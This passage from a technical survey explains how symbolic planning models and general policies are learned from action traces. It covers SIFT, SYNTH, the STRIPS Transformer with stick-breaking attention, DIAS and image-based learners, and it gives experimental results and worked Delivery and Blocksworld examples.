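Gösgens and colleagues proved that the true predicates pass the test on any set of traces. They also proved that every wrong candidate fails on some finite set of traces, provided that the learner also knows when two traces pass through the same state. So some finite amount of data is always enough for SIFT to learn a domain equivalent to the hidden one. The proof gives no way to determine when a user has enough data, and Gösgens and colleagues suspect that no general procedure can.

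The method can discard a correct predicate when its assumption that every effect changes something is false. For example, if a person can press "on" when a lamp is already lit, a log with two "on" actions in a row would eliminate the correct candidate {on[1], off[1]}. In their tutorial, Bonet and Geffner mention a standard planning domain, Satellite, that breaks the assumption. An error in the log can also eliminate a correct candidate, since a single contradiction is enough to discard a predicate. Gösgens and colleagues suggest waiting for several contradictions before discarding a predicate, but they haven't tested this.

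They tested SIFT on 14 domains. In all but the two domains where it failed, SIFT learned from five random traces, each 25 (Tower of Hanoi) to 800 actions long. They then checked each learned domain on a larger instance, such as the 15-puzzle after training on the 8-puzzle. The learned domain had to accept the action sequences possible there and reject a sample of impossible ones. In 12 of the 14 domains, it passed in all 25 repetitions. Fewer traces were often not enough. In Delivery, with 350 actions per trace, the success rate was 36% with one trace, 68% with two, 84% with three and 100% with four.

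SIFT can also learn from full state graphs, where the difference from the solvers is large. It processed the graph of the 8-puzzle, which has 181,440 states and 483,840 arrows, in a little over three hours.

The method usually finds more predicates than the domain's author wrote. In Blocksworld, it learns a relation that holds when two blocks touch, regardless of which is on top. In Gripper, it learns a predicate that is true when a ball is being held, regardless of which gripper holds it. These extra predicates are correct, but a planner doesn't need them.

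The two failures were Sokoban and Grid, where SIFT succeeded in 4% and 0% of the tests with traces of 10,000 actions. In Sokoban, a robot pushes boxes and can't pull them. A robot that moves at random soon gets the boxes stuck, and after that the trace contains little new information. On average, about 126 candidates survived, but only three were correct. When the researchers added an action for pulling boxes, traces of 300 actions were enough for a perfect score.

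Grid, where a robot uses keys to open locked cells, also has dead ends and a deeper problem. A locked cell can be opened only once in a trace, from one neighbouring cell, so the trace can't show that opening it from another side would have led to the same state. Gösgens and colleagues note that no number of plain traces is enough in this case. SIFT did learn both domains perfectly when the data showed which traces pass through the same state, and it learned Grid from plain traces after the researchers added an action for locking a cell again.

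### The price: actions must list all their objects

SIFT needs no information about states because their structure is, as Bonet and Geffner put it, "implicit in actions and their arguments". A STRIPS action can only change atoms about objects in its own argument list, so whoever writes the log has to name every object that the action affects.

People would normally describe a move in a sliding-tile puzzle as "up", but the STRIPS action has to name the tile, the cell it leaves and the cell it enters. In Delivery, a natural log might contain `move(c′)`, `pick(o1)` and `drop()`. SIFT can't learn the robot's position from such a log, because the entry for leaving cell c doesn't mention c. The only candidate left for the position is {move[1]}, which fails as soon as the robot enters the same cell twice. A critic could fairly say that the person who chose the arguments had already done part of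 the work.

The method in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) learns from actions that leave out some of the objects involved, but it needs information about the states. It uses STRIPS+, which extends STRIPS with variables that an action doesn't list but that its preconditions determine uniquely. The learning algorithm, SYNTH, receives the atoms that are true before and after each action and searches for descriptions that identify the missing objects.

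Take the 15-puzzle, with the action `up()`, which moves the empty square up one cell. SYNTH looks at all recorded states in which this action occurred, and tries conditions on an unknown object z₁:

1. "Some tile is on z₁" fits 15 cells, so it doesn't identify anything. "No tile is on z₁" fits exactly one cell in every state, so z₁ becomes the empty cell.
2. Given z₁, the condition "z₂ is directly above z₁" also fits exactly one cell.
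3. Given z₂, the condition "tile z₃ is on z₂" fits exactly one tile.

If a condition fits nothing in some state, SYNTH discards it. If it fits several objects, SYNTH adds further conditions until only one object is left. When it can't identify any new objects, it treats the ones it has found as ordinary arguments. It is then easy to see from the states that `up()` moves tile z₃ from z₂ to z₁.

Jansen and colleagues proved that SYNTH learns an equivalent domain from a suitable finite set of traces if the hidden domain allows the missing objects to be identified one at a time in this way. In experiments on 14 domains, SYNTH passed every test on new instances after learning from a single random trace of 100 to 10,000 steps. The full STRIPS versions of these domains have 133 action arguments in total, and the traces contained only 48 of them, with none for the two versions of the sliding-tile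 puzzle. Learning took between one second and 28 minutes.

The descriptions can depend on accidents of the training problem. In a version of Gripper with two rooms, SYNTH learned to identify the destination of `move()` as "the room where the robot is not", which would fit two rooms if there were three. It learned the same description for picking up and dropping a ball, where it did no harm because no requirement or effect used it. In a sliding puzzle with separate row and column coordinates, training on a 4 by 4 board produced invalid descriptions, so Jansen and colleagues had to train on a 5 by 5 board.

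SYNTH is a weaker answer to the critics than SIFT because people supply its predicates, though they needn't supply all of them. Jansen and colleagues removed the predicate for the empty square from a puzzle, and the predicates for "clear" and "on the table" from Blocksworld, and SYNTH still passed every test. It replaced the missing predicates with conditions such as "no block is on x".

### Inventing predicates and finding objects in turn

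*Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) runs two algorithms in a loop: SIFT, which invents predicates when the arguments are known, and SYNTH, which finds the arguments when the predicates are known. New predicates can reveal missing arguments, which can in turn lead to more predicates. The paper calls the general algorithm SYNTH+, and SIFT+ when it uses no information about states.

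To start, the loop needs a new kind of candidate called a mutex feature, a predicate whose last argument can have only one value at a time. In the Delivery log with `move(c′)`, `pick(o1)` and `drop()`, one such candidate becomes true of c′ when the robot does `move(c′)` and false of the cell it was true of before. It survives if, in the traces, it is never true of two cells at once and never added where it already holds. This is `robot-at`, which lets SIFT+ fill in the cell that the robot leaves and the cell where it picks something up. Another candidate becomes true of o with `pick(o)` and false of whatever object it held for with `drop()`. This is `hold`, which identifies the package the robot drops. The log now contains all the arguments that SIFT needs.

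How much else the learner has to observe depends on how much the actions leave out:

| Actions in the Delivery log | What the learner must also observe |
|---|---|
| `move(c, c′)`, `pick(o, c)`, `drop(o, c)` | nothing (SIFT is enough) |
| `move(c′)`, `pick(o)`, `drop()` | nothing |
| `up()`, `right()`, …, `pick(o)`, `drop()` | the robot's cell, and which cells are next to each other in which direction |
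| `up()`, `right()`, …, `pick()`, `drop()` | also the package in the robot's own cell, with at most one package per cell |

The last row is close to what an agent has in Minigrid, where actions have no arguments and the agent observes only its surroundings.

The guarantee requires more conditions than SIFT's. The agent must be able to return to the starting state from every state, which rules out dead ends. The predicates also must not depend on one another in a circle, because the loop can't start if finding an argument requires a predicate that requires that same argument. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and in the experiments the algorithm also learned domains with dead ends.

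SIFT+ learned a correct model in every domain tested, although the traces contained on average only 55% of the arguments that STRIPS needs. The traces did record when different routes led to the same state, which a plain log would not. The search can be slow. In Driverlog, a domain with drivers, trucks and packages, SIFT+ tested about 1.5 million mutex features and took 31 hours. SYNTH+ succeeded in three further tests, including the version of Delivery in the third row of the table, where it observed the robot's position and the grid layout and inferred where the packages were and which one the robot held.

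### The agent made of two cells

These methods still fail on the agent made of two green cells, one above the other. STRIPS+ can express how the agent moves, but SYNTH has to identify the cells one at a time, and a condition may mention an unnamed cell only once, which is not enough to tell the upper cell from the lower one.

Jansen and colleagues imposed these limits because checking arbitrary combinations of conditions is NP-hard, which means the worst cases take an impractically long time. SYNTH+ doesn't help, since it is equivalent to SYNTH when the learner observes every predicate.

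Critics say that people must supply symbols like the missing predicate for "top green cell", and none of these algorithms invents it. SIFT invents predicates that actions change directly, but this one is defined in terms of another predicate. Jansen and colleagues expect the same difficulty in learning the rules of Atari games from the colours on the screen, where one object can cover many cells.

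### What people still provide

These results refute the general claim that predicates have to come from people. The solvers invented both predicates and objects from a graph of unlabeled nodes, and SIFT invented predicates from logs that contained none. In both cases, tests showed that the symbols also worked on larger instances the learner had not seen. The remaining part of the objection concerns the input.

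Action names, for example, affect which predicates a learner finds. If a log used the word "handle" for both picking up and dropping, the example trace would contain three "handle" actions on o1. The candidate {handle[1]} would then be inconsistent, and SIFT could not find `hold`. When Bonet and Geffner gave the solver four labels for moves on a grid, one solution represented the row with a predicate that had more true atoms the further the robot had gone. With two labels, for horizontal and vertical moves, a solution used one simple predicate for each coordinate.

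Objects must also be tracked over time. In the logs, o1 is always the same package. If a camera system gave the package a new name each time the robot dropped it, no package would ever appear in two pick-ups, and the false candidate {pick[1]} would survive. The graph methods don't need object names, but they require knowing when two moments are the same state, which is no easier to establish. Rodriguez and colleagues relaxed this requirement by letting the solver decide whether certain nodes were the same state, and in simple grids it still learned correct models with many such nodes. Learning from images raises both the problem of tracking objects and the problem of recognizing repeated states.

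People also supply facts about each new instance. SIFT learns which moves were possible in its training grid, but a person has to specify where the walls are in the next one. Since the learned predicates have no names, a user who wants package 1 in cell 16 first has to work out which one means "at".

Finally, people choose the target language, and they chose tests to fit it. The data came from hidden domains written in STRIPS or STRIPS+, so a correct answer in that language always existed. The experiments show that a program can recover the symbols when the world has that form, but they don't show how often that is the case.

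## Can gradient descent find the same symbolic models?

The solvers, SIFT and SYNTH all find schemas by testing discrete candidates, without neural networks. Geffner has said that a network might do the search instead, and two studies from his group try this. The data again come from a hidden domain written in STRIPS, so researchers can check the learned model against the right answer. One reason to use gradient descent, according to Bonet and Geffner, is that the learner can then become a component of a larger network, such as one that starts from camera images. They also say the learning should be nearly perfect unless there is a logical reason why it can't be.

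### Predicting which actions are possible

Núñez-Molina and colleagues train transformers to predict whether each action in a sequence was possible at that point. Suppose a Delivery sequence starts with `pick(package1, cell3)` and `move(cell3, cell4)`. Then `pick(package2, cell4)` is impossible wherever package 2 is, because the robot's hand is full. A network that gets every prediction right can also list the actions that could come next, so the task is a version of the next-token prediction that language models train on.

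The network receives each concrete action as a single symbol with no internal structure, so `pick(package1, cell3)` and `pick(package2, cell3)` start out as unrelated as any other two actions. The learned models are therefore propositional, meaning they cover a fixed set of named objects, and a model for eight blocks doesn't apply to nine. SIFT is unsuitable for this input because its running time grows exponentially with the number of action names, and Blocksworld with eight blocks has 128.

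The networks trained on 100,000 random sequences of up to 50 actions, in which about half of the actions were impossible and labelled as such. SIFT uses only possible actions and learned a version of Blocksworld from five sequences of 85 actions. But SIFT, unlike the networks, was told which objects each action involved.

### The STRIPS Transformer

Whether an action is possible depends, for each atom it requires, only on the most recent earlier action that changed that atom. The requirement holds if that action added the atom and fails if it deleted the atom.

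Attention heads can do this kind of lookup. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves that transformers whose heads each attend to exactly one earlier position can recognize the same sets of sequences as linear temporal logic. This logic can express statements such as "there has been a pick since the last drop". Lin and Bercher (2022) had already shown that the possible action sequences of a STRIPS domain always form a set that linear temporal logic can describe.

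Núñez-Molina and colleagues used these results to design the STRIPS Transformer, which has a single layer with one attention head per atom. For each atom p and each action, the network learns three numbers between 0 and 1:

- Q, whether the action requires p;
- K, whether the action changes p;
- V, whether the action deletes p.

To check action i, the head for p gives each earlier action j a score S(i, j) = Q(i) · K(j), which is 1 only if action i requires p and action j changes it. The head turns these scores into weights and computes y_p, the weighted sum of the earlier actions' V values. If y_p is near 1, the last action to change p deleted it, so action i is impossible. The network combines the heads' outputs as 1 − Π (1 − y_p), which is close to 1 if any y_p is.

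Each learned number thus has a definite meaning in STRIPS. Núñez-Molina and colleagues proved that if the numbers match the hidden domain, the network classifies every sequence correctly. Because the network can represent the right answer, any failure must come from training.

### Stick-breaking attention

The head needs a way of turning scores into weights that favours the latest match. Núñez-Molina and colleagues took it from Tan, Courville and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention*:

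w(i, j) = S(i, j) · Π_{j<k<i} (1 − S(i, k)).

The name comes from the image of a stick of length 1. The most recent action breaks off a share equal to its score, the action before it takes its share of what remains, and so on back to the start. Suppose the robot has picked up package 1, dropped it and moved, and the network is checking whether it can now pick up package 2. The relevant atom is `handempty`:

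| Earlier action | Score | Stick-breaking weight | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pick(package1, cell3)` | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| `drop(package1, cell3)` | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| `move(cell3, cell4)` | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

Stick-breaking puts all the weight on the drop. Dropping a package adds `handempty`, so V is 0 for the drop, the head outputs 0, and the later pick-up is possible. Softmax, the usual method, splits most of the weight between the first pick-up and the drop, the two actions that changed the atom. V is 1 for the first pick-up, so the head outputs 0.42, which doesn't clearly show whether the later pick-up is possible. If we swap the first two actions, the robot ends up holding the package. The stick-breaking output changes to 1, but the softmax output stays at 0.42 because softmax by itself ignores order.

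Ordinary transformers handle this by adding information about position. Sinusoidal codes add to each token a pattern of numbers that depends on its place in the sequence. Rotary codes make the score between two tokens depend on the distance between them. With either code, the network can only learn how to use positions that occur in training. Stick-breaking attention needs no position codes.

Tan and colleagues compared softmax and stick-breaking attention on a task that resembles tracking atoms. The network reads a list of variables and their values, then must recall a variable's latest value as the values keep changing. A small softmax transformer with rotary position encodings handled up to 128 variables, and one with stick-breaking attention handled 192, the most they tested. In one example, the softmax network attended to a variable's first value instead of a later one.

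### Longer sequences

Núñez-Molina and colleagues also tested a second network, an ordinary multi-layer transformer except that it uses stick-breaking attention and no position codes. Its heads are not assigned to particular atoms, and its weights do not represent requirements or effects. They trained this network and the two standard variants on sequences of up to 50 actions and tested them on sequences of up to 200 (in the maze domain, the limits were 200 and 400). A sequence counted as correct only if the network classified every action in it correctly.

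| Domain (larger version) | Stick-breaking | Softmax, sinusoidal codes | Softmax, rotary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 99.8% | 23.7% | 36.3% |
| Ferry | 99.9% | 25.8% | 53.0% |
| Sliding-tile puzzle | 99.7% | 25.3% | 40.2% |
| Maze | 95.8% | 51.0% | 57.8% |
| Logistics | 98.7% | 28.1% | 41.2% |

All three networks had classified more than 99% of the training sequences correctly. The scores for sinusoidal codes are close to the share of test sequences that are no longer than the training sequences. The test lengths were spread evenly, so this share is about a quarter in four domains and half in the maze. A network that classified every sequence correctly up to the training length and misclassified all longer ones would get almost the same scores.

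Stick-breaking attention has its own problem with length if the scores aren't exactly 0 or 1. If each irrelevant action gets a score of 0.01, then 100 of them use up 63% of the stick before the head reaches the action that matters. Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, proves an upper bound on this error that grows linearly with sequence length and shrinks exponentially as the scores become sharper. He also proposes a discrete rule that avoids the error by having a head return only the value of the latest exact match. This rule has no useful gradient, so he trains the network with stick-breaking attention and gradually sharpens it into the discrete rule. The larger language models he trained this way only matched softmax models a little over half their size.

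### Getting a symbolic model out of the network

A network that classifies action sequences must be converted into a symbolic model before a planner can use it. The STRIPS Transformer can be converted simply by rounding Q, K and V to 0 or 1 and writing down the schemas. The ordinary transformer has no values that can be turned into schemas this way, so Núñez-Molina and colleagues added artificial actions to the sequences. For every atom p, `init-p` makes p true at the start, and `test-p` changes nothing but is possible only if p is true. To predict whether `test-handempty` is possible, the network has to keep track of whether the hand is empty.

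After training, the researchers replay the training sequences and use the network's predictions for every test after every action. This gives them a complete list of true atoms for each step. They make an atom a requirement of an action if it was true before at least 95% of the action's occurrences, and they give the action its most common effect on each atom. The 95% rule and the majority vote remove occasional errors by the network.

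They gave the resulting model to an ordinary planner. With the stick-breaking network, the planner solved every test problem in four of the five domains and 98% in the maze, although the problems had starting states and goals that didn't occur in training. The Blocksworld plans averaged 27 actions.

Surprisingly, the models that the researchers extracted from the two standard transformers using the short training sequences worked just as well, solving every problem in four domains and 98% in the maze. With models extracted from the long test sequences, the planner solved at most 32% of problems, and none in Blocksworld. So a network that fails beyond 50 actions can still yield a model that works at any length. An exact update rule doesn't depend on how many steps came before, so it can be learned from sequences short enough for the network to be reliable.

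The learner also gets information about states, because the `init-p` actions describe the starting state and the labels of the `test-p` actions describe the final one. The ordinary transformer gets its whole vocabulary of atoms from the tests, since there is one for every atom in the hidden domain. People therefore supply the atoms, and the transformer learns how they change. The STRIPS Transformer gets tests only for atoms in the goals, and it invents others. In its model of the action that stacks block A on block B, one requirement corresponds to "B is clear", and two correspond to no atom in the starting states or goals. The action deletes one of these two, and that one probably means "the gripper holds A".

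### The more symbolic network was harder to train

One might expect the STRIPS Transformer to learn better, since its form matches the answer. But it usually did worse than the ordinary transformer with stick-breaking attention. The table gives averages over three runs on the larger version of each domain, with the starting state described atom by atom:

| Domain | STRIPS Transformer: training accuracy | STRIPS Transformer: problems solved | Ordinary transformer: training accuracy | Ordinary transformer: problems solved |
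|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 54% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Ferry | 74% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Sliding-tile puzzle | 99% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Maze | 16% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Logistics | 96% | 88% | 100% | 100% |

The results varied greatly between runs. In Logistics, the best run was perfect on every measure, and the best Blocksworld run solved 94% of problems. When the model was wrong, the planner sometimes found no plan and sometimes returned one with an impossible action. In the sliding-tile puzzle, 29% of the plans contained an impossible action.

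Núñez-Molina and colleagues suspect that gradient descent gets stuck in poor solutions, and their experiments with less data support this. Networks usually fit small training sets more easily than large ones, but the STRIPS Transformer had lower training accuracy on small sets. It did poorly with fewer than 50,000 sequences, while the ordinary transformer needed only 1,000 to plan perfectly in Blocksworld.

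One reason may be that each head multiplies its parameters. In the simplest case, a head's output is Q · K · V, so the gradient for Q is K · V. Suppose a sequence contains an impossible second pick-up while the robot's hand is full. If the network hasn't yet learned that the first pick-up changes `handempty`, K is near 0, and the network gets almost no signal to learn that the second one requires `handempty`. The three numbers therefore have to be learned together. In the runs shown here, the researchers initialized Q and K between 0 and 0.1, so the signal was weak at the start. An ordinary transformer has far more weights and many ways of representing the same function, so small steps can generally find one of them more easily.

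For Geffner's position, the result shows that a formal language can be the right form for the answer without being a good form for the learner's weights. Putting symbols into the training data helped more. In Blocksworld with 100 possible starting states, adding the `test-p` actions raised the ordinary transformer's accuracy on long sequences from 87.1% to 98.5%, even though the transformer then had more to predict. The result supports Sutton's position in that the network with less built-in structure did better. But that network's attention mechanism favours recent matches, which is an inductive bias that suits STRIPS because the last action to change an atom determines whether it is true. Without that bias, the network didn't generalize to longer sequences.

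### DIAS: learning schemas with variables

Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026), in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, developed DIAS (Differentiable Induction of Action Schemas), a network that learns schemas with variables, which apply to any number of objects. Its input is a set of transitions, each with the state before an action, the action's name, and the state after it. The states are complete lists of atoms, so the predicates are known, but the action is given only as a name such as `pick`, without the objects it involved or how many there were.

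DIAS handles predicates with one or two arguments, so its version of Delivery has an object for the robot and writes `empty(robot)` for `handempty`. When the robot picks up package 1 in cell 3, the network has to learn that `pick` involves a robot, a package and a cell, and identify them as the robot, package 1 and cell 3. It does this in two stages.

In the first stage, a graph neural network computes a vector for every object from the atoms in the first state and the atoms that changed. Each action name has five slots, and each slot has a learned query that the network compares with the objects' vectors. A normalization step turns the results into probabilities and keeps two slots from selecting the same object. Each slot also has a learned weight that can switch it off, since most actions need fewer than five objects.

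In the second stage, DIAS applies a schema written in terms of slots. For every possible atom over the slots, such as `carrying(slot 2, slot 1)`, it has learned probabilities that the action adds the atom, deletes it or leaves it alone. It has similar probabilities that the action requires the atom to be true, requires it to be false, or doesn't depend on it. The predicted value of a concrete atom is

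new = old + p · ((1 − old) · add − old · del),

where "old" is 1 if the atom was true and 0 if not, "add" and "del" are the probabilities that the action adds or deletes it, and p is the probability that all requirements hold. If p is 1 and the probabilities are all 0 or 1, this is the ordinary STRIPS update.

Suppose slot 2 holds the robot with certainty, and slot 1 holds package 1 with probability 0.9 and package 2 with probability 0.1. The schema adds `carrying(slot 2, slot 1)` with probability 0.8, and its requirements hold. The network then predicts `carrying(robot, package1)` with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and `carrying(robot, package2)` with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. In the real next state, the first atom is true and the second is false, so the loss from these two atoms is −ln 0.72 − ln 0.92 = 0.41. The loss falls to 0.22 if slot 1 holds package 1 with probability 1, or to 0.21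 if the schema instead adds the effect with probability 1. Training can therefore improve the choice of objects and the rule at the same time.

This loss alone would not teach the network any requirements. Every transition in the data comes from an action that was possible, so a `pick` schema with no requirements predicts them perfectly. Reiter and colleagues therefore add a second loss that favours as many requirements and as few effects as possible. Where this conflicts with predicting the next state, they correct the gradient to prioritise the prediction. After training, they keep only the slots, requirements and effects with a probability above one half. The result is a list of ordinary schemas that the planner can use without the network.

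Reiter and colleagues' full system learned the model exactly in 56 of 70 runs. It did so in only 12 without the preference for more requirements, and in five without the rule that gives priority to the prediction. Without the preference, 64 of the 70 learned models still allowed everything that was possible, but most also allowed things that were not.

### Results of DIAS

Reiter and colleagues trained DIAS on random walks in one small instance of each of 14 domains, with ten runs per domain. They then tested structural generalization by sampling 1,500 states from three larger instances and checking whether the learned schemas produced exactly the same next states as the hidden domain. In Delivery, for example, the training instance had 15 objects and the largest test instance had 81.

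From action names alone, DIAS learned nine domains perfectly in all ten runs, including Delivery, Blocksworld and the sliding-tile puzzle. It learned the Tower of Hanoi and Logistics in nine runs and Sokoban in two. In Sokoban, the random walks get boxes stuck, which was also a problem for SIFT. In the Tower of Hanoi, the training walks covered at most 223 of the 2,187 states. In the failed Logistics run, the preference for more requirements led DIAS to learn a schema for unloading a package that required the city to have a second location besides the airport, which was always true in the training instance but not in the tests.

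The learned schemas are much longer than the originals. The 47 original schemas have 175 requirements in total, while the learned ones average about 2,260. Most of the learned requirements are harmless because they hold in every state the agent can reach, such as the requirement that a block isn't on top of itself. But they make the schemas harder to read, whereas Geffner's solvers look for short descriptions.

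When Reiter and colleagues supplied the objects of each action as well as its name, DIAS learned 13 of the 14 domains in every run. The exception was Satellite, where satellites turn towards targets, calibrate their instruments and take pictures. The agent can calibrate an instrument that is already calibrated, or take a picture it already has, and then nothing changes. That happened in 78% of the picture-taking transitions and 11% of the calibrations. DIAS can explain the lack of change either by the effect already holding or by the action's requirements not being met. It therefore has no reason to reject a false requirement such as "the instrument is not yet calibrated", and it adds the requirement because it prefers to have more of them. SIFT's guarantee fails in Satellite for the same reason.

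Reiter and colleagues then changed the domain so that every action has an effect. DIAS now learned it in every run when given the objects, but in none of the ten runs when given only the action names. The calibration action involves a satellite, an instrument and a target, but it changes only the instrument. The learned schema kept only one of the three, so it lost the requirement that the satellite point at the right target. The loss encourages the network to find the objects it needs to predict the change, and it doesn't need the other two for that.

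Balyo and colleagues published a symbolic algorithm in 2024, called L1, that learns from the same kind of input by repeatedly calling a SAT solver. They ran it on one of the training walks from each of 13 domains, and it learned six of the domains exactly. On the other seven, it missed requirements it cannot express, such as those about objects that no effect mentions. DIAS did better on those seven, but its advantage comes largely from a richer set of possible schemas, which a solver could in principle also search.

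DIAS also needed tuning. Reiter and colleagues used preliminary runs to choose the weight of the second loss for each domain, and these weights differ by a factor of up to 100. With a single weight for all domains, DIAS learned the domain exactly in at most 49 of 70 runs, instead of 56. This is a milder form of the trial and error that Geffner criticizes in deep learning, although here the researchers can tell exactly which domains DIAS learned correctly.

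### Noise

A single error in the data can lead SIFT to a wrong result, and one hope for gradient descent is that it will tolerate errors. Reiter and colleagues tested this by flipping the truth values of randomly chosen atoms in the training states.

| Average flipped atoms per transition | Runs that learned the exact domain, out of 70 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56 |
| 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 |

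The effect depended strongly on the domain. DIAS still learned Delivery and the sliding-tile puzzle in every run with two flips per transition, but one flip was enough to prevent it from learning Blocksworld, Driverlog, Logistics, Spanner or Visitall exactly. In several domains the likely cause is that noise occasionally makes a true requirement look false. If a package seems to be missing from the robot's cell in a few percent of pick-ups, the network may drop the requirement that it be there. Adding training examples made learning reliable with two flips in only one of five domains that Reiter and colleagues studied more closely, Delivery.

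At four flips there were at least as many false changes as real ones, yet four domains were still learned correctly in some runs. But a camera system would also make systematic errors, such as always missing a package in a dark corner, and random flips don't test for those.

### Replacing the symbolic effects with a network

To test whether the STRIPS form itself helps, Reiter and colleagues replaced the learned table of effects in DIAS with a small neural network and kept the rest the same. The network receives the atoms that hold among the selected objects and predicts which of them change. This variant resembles the recurrent independent mechanisms of Goyal, Bengio and their colleagues. It is more expressive than STRIPS because an action's effect can depend on the state.

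The variant learned the exact model in 82 of 140 runs, compared with 110 for DIAS. DIAS learned nine of the domains in every run. The variant did the same on six of them and learned Visitall in nine runs out of ten, but it never learned Driverlog or Spanner. It also never learned Logistics, where DIAS succeeded in nine runs. It did better than DIAS only on Sokoban, with five successful runs against two. Reiter and colleagues didn't tune the variant separately, so the gap may partly reflect settings that suited DIAS. Even where the variant succeeded, its effects weren't schemas, so a planner would have to run the network for every step it considers.

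The more symbolic design was better in DIAS and worse among the transformers, likely because the models receive different feedback. DIAS is trained on the state after every action, so its error on each effect is corrected directly, and only the choice of objects is hidden. The STRIPS Transformer is trained only on whether an action was possible, and must infer from this which atoms exist and which actions change or require them. If this explanation is right, a symbolic form helps a gradient learner when the data show the symbols and hinders it when it has to invent them. But the two studies differ in many other ways, and nobody has varied the feedback alone.

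### Starting from images

Both studies replace perception with clean symbols. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2026) trains networks on image sequences without action labels. One network predicts the atoms in each image, another predicts which action happened, and a third learns the action schemas. People supply the predicates, the names and argument lists of the actions, and the first and last states of each sequence.

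Gradient descent alone often got stuck. Picking up a block from the table looks much like lifting it off another block, so confusing the two gives a lower loss than choosing an unrelated action, and small steps don't lead from the wrong action to the right one. The networks also reinforced one another's mistakes, as the rules and the digit reader did in the experiments by Thoma and colleagues. Xi and colleagues therefore added a solver for integer programs. In each round of training after a short start-up phase, it takes three or four sequences, finds the logically consistent states, actions and schemas closest to the networks' predictions, and returns them as training labels. The system recovered the correct schemas in all six test settings with the solver, but only in Logistics and the sliding-tile puzzle without it. However, the sequences had only three to nine steps, and the computation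 the solver needs grows quickly with their length.

*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) uses a solver for the whole search for predicates and action rules. A network turns photographs of a table into a graph of distinct situations, and the solver looks for atoms and actions that explain the graph, much as Bonet and Geffner's did. The solver also helps recognize repeated states. On real photographs, the network split 71 situations into 111, and the solver gave duplicates the same atoms, which brought the number back to 71. Planning with the resulting rules reached the goal in every test, while searching the network's own graph reached it in 93.5% of tests.

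Ajith and Chamzas also compared their system with LatPlan, which turns each image into a string of bits and learns by gradient descent which bits each action switches on or off. LatPlan solved fewer problems, and the plans improved when they gave LatPlan's graph to the solver. But the solver's rules are propositional, so a new object on the table requires new photographs and a new search.

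## Learning general policies as rules over features

Even with a perfect action model, a planner has to search for a new plan for every instance. A general policy avoids this search by determining which moves to make in any state of any instance.

STRIPS can't express a strategy, and a fixed list of actions doesn't work across instances, because an action such as `pick(package57, cell80)` doesn't exist in an instance with two packages. Geffner uses a language that he and Bonet introduced in 2018, which doesn't refer to particular objects or actions.

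### The policy language

A feature is a function that has a value in every state of every instance of a domain. A Boolean feature is true or false ("the robot holds a package"). A numerical feature is a whole number from 0 upwards ("the number of undelivered packages").

A policy is a set of rules of the form C ↦ E. The conditions C can test only whether a Boolean feature is true or false and whether a numerical feature is zero or positive. The effects E can require a Boolean feature to become true or false, or a numerical feature n to rise (n↑) or fall (n↓). A question mark (n?) allows any change. Features that E doesn't mention must keep their values. In each state, the agent may make any move that fits at least one rule.

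In Blocksworld, suppose the goal is `clear(x)`, which means that nothing stands on block x. Let H be true if the gripper holds a block, and let n be the number of blocks above x. Two rules are enough:

- Pick: {¬H, n > 0} ↦ {H, n↓}
- Put aside: {H} ↦ {¬H}

If blocks A, B and C stand on x, with A at the top, the policy produces this sequence:

| Action | H | n |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | false | 3 |
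| pick up A | true | 2 |
| put A on the table | false | 2 |
| pick up B | true | 1 |
| put B on the table | false | 1 |
| pick up C | true | 0 |

The robot reaches the goal in three picks and two put-asides. The pick rule requires n to fall, so the robot can't take a block from another tower. The put-aside rule doesn't mention n, so n must stay the same. The robot therefore can't put A back above x, but it may put A on the table or on another tower. With m blocks above x, the same two rules reach the goal in m picks and m − 1 put-asides, which is 1,999 actions when m is 1,000.

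*General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) gives a policy for Delivery with four features. H is true if the robot holds a package, t is the robot's distance to the target cell, u is the number of undelivered packages, and p is the robot's distance to the nearest undelivered package, which is set to 0 while the robot holds one.

| Rule | Conditions | Effects |
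|---|---|---|
| Approach a package | ¬H, p > 0 | p↓, t? |
| Pick it up | ¬H, p = 0 | H |
| Carry it to the target | H, t > 0 | t↓ |
| Drop it | H, t = 0, u > 0 | ¬H, u↓, p? |

On the 4 by 4 grid from the first section, the robot and package 1 start in cell 3, package 2 is in cell 9, and the target is cell 16. The robot picks up package 1, carries it four cells and drops it, which reduces u from 2 to 1 and sets p to 4. It then walks four cells to package 2 and delivers it, taking 16 actions in total.

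The approach rule needs t? because each step on a grid changes the robot's distance to the target, so without t? no move would fit the rule. Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, use the mistake of leaving out t? to show how easily a person can write a policy that looks right but fails.

A policy solves an instance if every sequence of moves it allows ends in a goal state. This is the case exactly when the policy is closed, safe, and acyclic. A closed policy always allows some move until the robot reaches the goal. A safe policy never leads to a dead end, a state from which the goal is out of reach. An acyclic policy never returns to an earlier state.

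### Generating candidate features

People wrote the policies above, but a program that learns one first needs a set of features. Francès and colleagues generate these features from the domain's predicates with a grammar based on description logic, a family of logics for defining classes of objects.

A predicate with one argument defines a set of objects, and a predicate with two arguments defines a set of pairs. The grammar builds new sets from these with operations such as "not", "and", "related to some member of" and "related only to members of". It can also follow a relation through any number of steps, for example using `on` to build the set of blocks directly or indirectly on x. The size of that set is the feature n from the clear(x) policy. If a set never has more than one member in the training data, its size becomes a Boolean feature.

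For each predicate in the goal, the grammar also has a copy that describes the goal instead of the current state. Comparing `at` with its goal copy gives the set of packages that aren't yet where they should be, and hence u. Another construction gives the length of the shortest path between two sets of objects along a relation, such as the number of `adj` steps from the robot's cell to the nearest cell with an undelivered package.

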